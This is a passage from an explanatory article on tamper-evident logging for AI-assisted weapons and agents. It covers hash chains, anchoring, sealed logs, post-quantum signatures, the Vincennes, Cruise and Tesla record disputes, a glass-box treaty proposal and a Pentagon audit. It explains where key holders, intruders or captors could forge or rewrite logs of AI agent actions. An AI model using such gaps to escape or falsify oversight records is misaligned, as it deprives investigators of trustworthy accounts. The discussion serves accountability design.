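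A deposit protects only what was in the log at the time of the deposit. With one entry a second and 100 entries to a batch, an owner has up to 100 seconds to change an entry before depositing the batch's root. The owner could also claim that the network was down and deposit an edited version an hour later. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that an outside observer watch for late deposits. For a weapon, deposits should go out at fixed times rather than after a fixed number of entries, because an enemy would see from a sudden rush of deposits that the battery was busy.

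Recorders can also anchor one another's logs. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two devices exchange their latest hashes and each writes the other's into its own log. To alter one battery's log unnoticed, an insider would then have to rewrite its neighbours' logs too. An army could still do this if it owned all the batteries, but not if one of them belonged to an ally.

### Storage and chips that resist tampering

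Hardware can make some changes to a log difficult rather than just visible. Schneier and Kelsey list write-once discs and paper printouts as ways to prevent deletion. They mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose, since an intruder can't erase printed pages over the network.

Many products sold as write-once storage are ordinary disks with software that blocks overwriting. An insider with access to the disk can bypass the software, and Crosby and Wallach note that the security of "write only" appliances depends on their working correctly. Even with a true write-once disc, the owner can burn a new one with a different history and throw the old one away, though an anchored root would expose the swap.

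A secure module is a chip or small device that holds keys, does the calculations that use them and is supposed to break rather than reveal them. In *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023) planned to use one to protect a monitor for robots. They considered two kinds of attack, one of which was malicious software with ordinary user rights. They defended against it by isolating the monitor from other programs on the same computer, which caused almost no slowdown in tests with a chat program.

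The researchers adapted SealFS, a file system that seals log files, to protect the log against an attacker with full control of the computer. Before the mission, the secure module generates a long string of random data, and the engineers store a copy somewhere safe. For each entry, the module takes the next piece of the string as a key, overwrites that piece with new random data, and calculates a MAC that covers the entry, its length and its position in the log. An attacker who takes over the robot finds only the unused part of the string. Investigators with the copy can check every entry in order. The module also records how much of the string it has used, so investigators who recover it can tell whether the end of the log is missing.

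SealFS uses fresh random keys instead of calculating each key from the last one, so it needs more storage. If the fictional battery wrote 10 entries a second and used 32 bytes of key for each, it would use about 28 megabytes of key a day. That is little for a disk but a lot for many secure modules. Abela and colleagues mention a later version of SealFS that needs less storage. They were still building the full system when they published, and they report no measurements of the sealed log.

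They prefer a separate module to the secure areas built into ordinary processors because those areas share circuits with the rest of the chip, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on the versions from Intel, AMD and ARM. A separate module is slower but offers fewer ways to attack it. However, the owner still has the module and has years to try to open it.

### The gap between an event and its seal

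An entry is unprotected from the moment something happens until the recorder seals it. Designers can shorten this gap by sealing each entry immediately, but then the system may have to wait for the seal.

Software for recording AI agents includes examples of both approaches. *NovaFabric* never makes the agent wait. The agent's computer writes unsigned records to local storage, and a separate program signs and uploads them later. An intruder who reaches the storage can change the records before the program signs them. If the storage fills up, the system drops or summarises events.

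*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a program called Aegis that works the other way round. It intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against a set of rules and produces a signed, hash-chained record. This took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at least 23.1 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. The delay is negligible for a language model that needs several seconds to answer. In the fictional battery, the median delay would use most of a 10-millisecond cycle and the slow cases would take more than two cycles.

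Most of that time probably goes on the checks and on passing messages between programs, because sealing alone can be much faster. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds to seal an entry, including formatting it and adding it to the chain. That is half a percent of the battery's cycle. But about one entry in 100 took 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a signed deposit at the end of each batch. The tests ran in Python on an ordinary computer with mostly artificial data, so they are only a rough guide to how fast a weapon's recorder would be.

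The simplest arrangement for the battery is to put the recorder at the far end of a one-way link, like a passive monitor. Signing then never delays the pipeline, and an intruder in the pipeline can't reach entries that have already crossed the link. The recorder can chain each entry within microseconds and sign the batches when it has spare capacity. This shrinks the gap to the time an entry takes to cross the link and enter the chain.

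Central storage can become a bottleneck if many weapons report at once. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent records from 314 machines to one *NovaFabric* server system, the system lost none but accepted only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 27 seconds. Each weapon should therefore seal its own entries instead of relying on a distant server.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale gives buyers a convenient minimum standard, but it leaves out anchoring, and an owner with the signing key can meet the highest level and still rewrite the whole log. *NovaFabric* detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that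 no later check will detect.

### A weapon out of contact

An attack drone may fly for hours without a link, as the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia did. It can't anchor its log externally during the flight, and the enemy may get hold of the recorder. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that rarely have contact with a trusted machine, and most of it would work on such a drone.

Before launch, the crew load the first key into the drone and give a copy to whoever will check the log. They also anchor the launch record, including the permitted targets and who approved them, as the opening entry. This proves that a flight took place, so nobody can later delete the whole log unnoticed.

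During the flight, the recorder encrypts each entry before adding it to the chain. It derives the encryption key from the same evolving key that protects the entry against changes,

Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ),

where Wⱼ is the type of entry, and then erases both keys. A captor who opens the recorder finds encrypted entries and one key that fits none of them. Defenders who want to learn how the drone recognises propane tanks would get nothing from the log, though they could still study the software itself. This removes one of the owner's reasons for not keeping a log.

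However, the captor can use the remaining key to write new entries. An enemy who recovers an unexploded drone could add a target the drone never had, such as a hospital, and show the log to the press. The forged entry would pass every check if it came after the last real one. Schneier and Kelsey admit that nobody can be certain when a takeover happened, because a successful intruder need not leave a trace. It would help if the recorder erased its key on impact or when a sensor detected that somebody had opened the casing. An investigator should also distrust any entry later than the last time other evidence, such as radar tracks, shows the drone in flight.

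If the drone returns, the crew deliver the log and anchor its final root. Until then, the log is protected against outsiders and captors, but an owner with the first key could rewrite the record of the whole flight. This exposure lasts for the mission plus any delay by the owner. Sending the current 32-byte root by radio once during the flight would split that period in two, but might reveal the drone's position.

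A remote gun battery could use one of two easier methods that Schneier and Kelsey describe. Couriers can carry the opening messages on diskettes, or, if the site has only a voice line, someone can read out a hash shortened to 20 digits. An owner with time to prepare could find two opening messages with the same 20 digits, so it is safer to read out the full 78-digit hash, which takes about a minute. The crew could read out the latest root the same way at the end of every shift.

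### Signatures that have to last for decades

The statute of the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, so a court in 2056 may want to examine a log from 2026. By then somebody may have broken the signature scheme that protects the log. Anyone could then forge a log, date it 2026 and sign it with the old key, and a genuine log would be hard to tell from a fake.

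Large quantum computers would break the most common signature schemes, but mathematical attacks that don't need a quantum computer may threaten them sooner. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described these as flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

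The statement doesn't name the affected schemes, so outsiders can't tell whether the elliptic-curve signatures used by *NovaFabric*, Aegis and *Agent Flight Recorder* are among them. A designer choosing a scheme for a log now has to allow for the possibility that they are.

The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards rest on different mathematics. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency that week urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Under US law, those systems include weapons.

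A signature scheme labelled post-quantum may still be insecure. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Among the NIST standards, ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which a tamper-evident log needs anyway. A designer could sign the log with both. Investigators would then have to require both signatures to be valid, because if they accepted either one alone, a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns of this danger in systems that support several schemes during a changeover.

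Post-quantum signatures are large. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 and the smallest SLH-DSA signature 7,856. If the battery wrote 10 entries a second and signed each with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, the signatures would take up almost 9 gigabytes a day. Signing one Merkle root a minute with both would take about 15 megabytes a day and protect the same entries, though new entries would wait up to a minute for a signature.

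In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the recorder can encrypt its first key with a public-key method such as RSA and send it to the trusted machine. An enemy who recorded that message and later captured the log could wait until someone breaks the encryption, then calculate every key and read every entry. Loading the key by cable before launch avoids sending the message.

Hash chains and Merkle trees should stay secure longer than signatures, since quantum computers are expected to weaken a 256-bit hash much less. If several independent bodies have kept a copy of an old root, the log it covers remains good evidence even after the signatures fail. An army can also protect its existing logs by combining their roots into one new tree, signing that tree's root with a post-quantum scheme and anchoring it. It has to do this before anyone can break the old signatures, because after that the logs being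 protected could already be forgeries.

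## Who holds the log, what it omits and who may read it

An army can hide a bad strike without breaking the log's hash chain, and cryptography does little to prevent this. The army can leave awkward facts out of the log from the start, let somebody enter false information, or refuse to show the log to anyone.

### What investigators need to reconstruct a decision

Suppose investigators want to know why the fictional battery shot down a light aircraft. They would need the following items.

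| Item in the log | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Radar and camera data | What could the pipeline have seen? |
| Versions of the model, its settings and its databases | Which software chose the label, and with which friendly codes? |
| Labels, scores and rankings, including earlier ones | When did the pipeline go wrong? |
| Alarms, and the screen on which each appeared | Could the crew have known? |
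| Approvals, refusals and overrides, with names | Who decided? |
| When each item appeared and when somebody responded | How long did anyone look at it? |

With the first two items, investigators can rerun the original classifier on the original data. If its label differs from the logged one, the entry is false or an input is missing. This is one of the few ways to catch an entry that was already wrong when the recorder sealed it. Many current models use random numbers, so the log must also include the random seed for each run.

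The army also has to keep a copy of the model used in each strike. If models change as fast as the Pentagon wants, that model may be several versions old by the time investigators start work. If it ran on a supplier's computers, the contract must require the supplier to keep a copy.

Sensor data take up the most space. A single camera that produces 5 megabits a second fills 54 gigabytes a day, and raw radar data can take far more, so a designer will want to keep the full data only around important moments. A recorder that keeps them only around the monitor's alarms will discard the images of every failure the monitor missed, and one that keeps them only around shots will discard the images of attacking drones that the battery wrongly ignored. Keeping the data around every alarm, shot and override, plus a random sample of everything else, is safer. Staff could also use the random sample for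 their weekly check of labels against the truth.

Recording how long a person spent on a decision takes only two timestamps. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a program that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza. The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and described the human role as "a stamp of approval". Investigators could use a log with both timestamps to confirm or refute such an account.

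Even a log of approvals alone sets an upper limit. If one person approves n targets in a working time of T, the average time per target is at most

T / n.

The director of the US agency that runs Maven said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and praised a targeting team of only 20 people. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally in an hour, they could spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each. A long interval doesn't prove that anyone thought carefully, because a target may sit on an unattended screen, but an interval of 5 seconds is too short for anyone to check a building's history.

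### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

No public survey shows which of these items military logs usually omit. In the known cases, investigators have mostly lacked records that connect the software to a particular human decision.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence, which didn't explain how it had happened.

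Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Both answers could be true if nobody recorded which strikes the software had contributed to, because investigators would then find no sign of AI even if it had played a part. Or another office may hold the record, and the spokesperson may not have had access to it. In either case, the family can't find out whether AI was involved.

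The gap also prevents analysts from checking whether AI-aided strikes kill more civilians than others, because they can't tell which strikes were AI-aided. A single yes-or-no field would be enough for a first comparison. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts like that of western Iraq. It has also reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology behind the choice of target. The agency that runs Maven has since introduced a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, but the label would help investigators only if staff copied it into the strike record.

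A log can also easily miss warnings and objections. The analyst's note about the Minab school was in a separate system, so even a perfect log of the targeting database would have shown every revalidation of the target without the analyst's doubt. A targeting log should therefore record which other systems staff searched, what they found, and who dismissed any warnings.

### The recordings from the USS Vincennes

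A log can be most useful when all the witnesses agree on a false account. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one wrongly reported that it was sending a military jet's identification code.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar tracks and identification signals. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military investigation, found from the recordings that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off to about 12,000 feet and had sent only a civilian code. The operator who read the military code may have left the identification equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what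 the crew perceived.

Without the recordings, investigators would have had several consistent witnesses and no strong reason to doubt them. But the recordings showed what data the computer held, not what each person saw, so they couldn't explain why someone read a rising altitude as a falling one. To investigate that, a log would need to include what each screen displayed and what the crew said to each other.

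The case also shows that the owner of a good record can release some facts and misstate others. The Navy released evidence that contradicted its own crew, so armed forces do not always hide such evidence. Yet American officials said that the ship was in international waters, although the Navy knew its position all along. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer at the time of the shootdown, acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

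### What Cruise left out and what Tesla couldn't find

How owners handle logs is better documented for civilian cars, because regulators and courts can compel companies to answer. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the collision threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

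Cruise had video of all this, and its staff tried to play it for regulators the next day. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. California's motor vehicle department, which said it learned about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

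The regulators needed the right to obtain the video itself instead of the company's description of it. A tamper-evident seal would not have helped, because nobody altered the video. It also helped that two agencies compared what they knew, much as auditors have to compare the histories that a log's owner shows each of them.

A central question in the Tesla case was whether a record existed at all. In 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot software ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla said it did not have the detailed crash data the plaintiffs wanted. An outside expert examined the car's computer and found signs that the car had sent a file with the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla eventually found the file on its servers and denied hiding it on purpose. In August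 2025 a jury found the company partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

The expert in the Florida case succeeded because the plaintiffs had access to the car's computer and the data on it were readable. After a strike, the people with the wreckage are often on the other side, like the investigators in Zaporizhzhia, and they can't read the log if the weapon encrypts it in case of capture. Designers could keep the contents secret but anchor a short receipt for every file the weapon uploads, so that the owner couldn't deny having had the file.

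### A treaty in which states keep their own records

A much older proposal combines secret records with outside checks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose ways to enforce a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Remotely controlled weapons would remain legal, so a state could cheat by adding an autonomous mode to one of them, perhaps with just a software switch. They argue that proving no such mode exists is virtually impossible and that states would reject the attempt as too intrusive, so inspectors should check after an attack whether a human ordered it.

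The scheme works as follows:

1. A recorder at the operator's console collects what the operator is shown, video of the operator's hands and screen, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the recorder hashes the data from just before the order up to the order itself. It stores the hash with the time, and the state keeps the data.
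3. A recorder on the weapon detects the shot, stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data, and receives the console's hash over the normal data link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, download the hashes and check that the recorders work.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the data and compares them with the hash.

The design of the recorders would be public, so Gubrud and Altmann call them glass boxes instead of black boxes. The state commits to its record at the moment of the attack, before anyone knows which attacks the inspectors will question, so it can't tailor the record to a later accusation.

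If the console recorded an order at 14:02:07.1 and the weapon fired at 14:02:07.6, the order could have caused the shot. If the weapon fired with no earlier order on record, it may have acted by itself. This test depends on two clocks, and if they differ by more than half a second, an authorized shot may seem to come before its order. In the proposal, the console sends its hash to the weapon just after the engagement. If it sent the hash with the order, the weapon's clock could show which came first.

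States might accept such a scheme because it also protects them. An army falsely accused of letting a machine attack a hospital could open one record and clear itself. The scheme has several weaknesses, but designers could fix some of them.

A thief who stole the organisation's database would learn when and how often each weapon had fired, because the times are stored next to the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore too optimistic when they write that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". The recorder could instead put the time inside the hashed data and reveal it only during an inquiry, although the thief could still count the entries.

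They also want states to reveal selected details of an attack. If the whole record has a single hash, inspectors must see all of the record to verify any part. If the recorder hashed the record in pieces and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree, the state could let inspectors view and verify the video of the operator's hands without revealing the radar data.

The record also covers only the moments before the attack. In Minab, the decisive error had been in a database for about ten years. A glass box would have recorded a person giving an order based on an official target list, and inspectors would have found nothing wrong. A fuller record would need to include a hash of the target's file, with its sources and their dates.

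The most serious objection is that a state planning to cheat would leave the glass boxes off. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons, and they expect the large-scale development and testing behind powerful autonomous weapons to be hard to hide. Their argument was stronger in 2013, when armed drones were expensive and few countries had them. Inspectors could not regularly check every drone that costs a few hundred dollars, and the recorder might cost more than the drone. Inspectors could still check every large weapon and the consoles, which crews reuse.

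Finally, a glass box records commands but not judgement. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Proving that the person thought about it is harder still. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a crew that approved every recommendation in two seconds would still leave a complete record of human orders. Inspectors would also have to check how long the crew spent on each decision.

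The ban would exempt missile defences that must act faster than people can, as long as a human supervised them. The fictional battery might therefore be legal even in automatic mode, but it would still have to carry the recorders.

### Secrecy and outside readers

Armed forces have good reasons to keep targeting logs secret. An enemy who read the battery's log would learn how far away it recognises a drone, which decoys fool it and how many alarms the crew ignore. A log of planned strikes could expose an informant. Publishing a system's failures while its software is still in use could get people killed.

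The reasons for keeping a log secret are strongest when the log is recent, and they weaken at different speeds. If an army replaces its models every few months, an old model's scores will soon be of little use to an enemy, but an informant's identity may stay sensitive for decades. An army could therefore release some parts of a log much earlier than others, which blanket classification would prevent.

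Secrecy is also a much better argument against publication than against every kind of outside check. An army can choose among several readers.

| Reader | What they could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The army's own investigators | Everything | They judge their colleagues and superiors |
| A national auditor with security clearance | Everything, or nearly | The auditor belongs to the same state |
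| An ally | Agreed parts | The ally may share the blame |
| A treaty organisation | Hashes, and records on request | The state can refuse the request |
| A court | Records that bear on one case | It may take years |
| Victims and the public | A summary | The owner writes it |

An army can give the hashes to a treaty organisation or an ally while revealing almost nothing secret, as long as the hashes don't reveal when the weapons fire. Sharing them also makes every later inquiry more reliable, including the army's own. Protecting tactical information is therefore not a sufficient reason to refuse.

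When a state refuses to open a record, a court may have to decide what to infer from the refusal. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders about a passage through Albanian waters. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal that the events themselves didn't support. The statute of the International Criminal Court lets states protect national security information, but judges may draw inferences from missing evidence in some circumstances.

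A hash proves that a record existed, so a treaty that required hashes of the logs could also require investigators to presume that any matching data a state failed to produce would have counted against that state. This presumption would give states a reason to look after their logs. It would be unfair to an army that had lost the data when an enemy shelled its headquarters, so the treaty should also require a second copy in another place.

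### Rules for civilian machines and for weapons

The law already requires some machines, most of them civilian, to keep logs. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask suppliers for access.

The Act's strictest logging requirements apply to systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Their logs must show when somebody used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. A targeting system needs a similar log. However, the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police may therefore have to keep these records when they use software to match a face to a name in a database, while an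 army using similar software to find a target does not.

Six months would also be too short a time to keep a weapon's log. The public has waited longer than that for the Minab findings, and a war crimes trial may come decades after the event.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane by themselves while the driver does something else. Each car must record when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. Each event must be traceable to a software version. The recorder has to resist manipulation and hold at least 2,500 entries. Much like a glass box, it shows whether the person or the software was in control. It doesn't show what the software detected, so its data wouldn't have explained why Uber's car kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg.

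Governments have made much less progress on weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the December draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It says states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. Investigators can't do this without records, but the draft contains no duty to keep any. Since the mechanisms are internal, each state would investigate itself.

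Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued in March 2026 that understanding a weapon's effects depends partly on traceability, the ability to follow a result back to its causes. Negotiators apparently added traceability to a later draft, because Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists it among the references removed from the final version. The final version also dropped explainability, predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. The negotiating group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, so any member could have blocked a stronger one.

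A duty to keep records may still return. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

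| Rule | What the system must record | Who outside may read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk civilian systems | Events throughout its lifetime | Regulators, on request |
| UN Regulation 157, cars | Who was in control, and when | Whoever national law allows |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Nothing specific | Nobody specific |
| UN weapons draft of December 2025 | Nothing specific | Nobody, since investigations are internal |

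States might accept a record-keeping duty more easily than limits on the weapons themselves, because it wouldn't stop them from using any weapon. Supporters of a ban could object to it for the same reason. The strongest duty compatible with secrecy would probably be to record every engagement, deposit the record's hash and open the record to an agreed reader after an incident.

### What the congressional audit found

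In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the Pentagon, has access to some of this material. *Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO audit for Congress published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. It reviewed projects including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Between June and August 2025, GAO auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six said they had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles.

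"Don't know" is a weaker answer than "no", and GAO looked at only ten projects, which it warns can't represent the whole department. Even if it had picked them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials think the real number is higher.

The seven positive answers also call for some caution because they describe plans, and the survey ended five months before the Pentagon adopted its strategy of putting speed first. A team could also answer yes if it monitored a system's outputs on a live display without saving them, but investigators would then have no record of those outputs.

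The audit suggests that the Pentagon has few people available to set common standards for monitoring and records. Its responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, as Military Times also reports. A council meant to help parts of the Pentagon share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the pause.

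The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs, but by 22 October it had done neither, according to KJZZ. Officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during the office's reorganisation. The armed services and agencies do most of the work themselves, so each may end up deciding separately what its systems record and how long it keeps the data.
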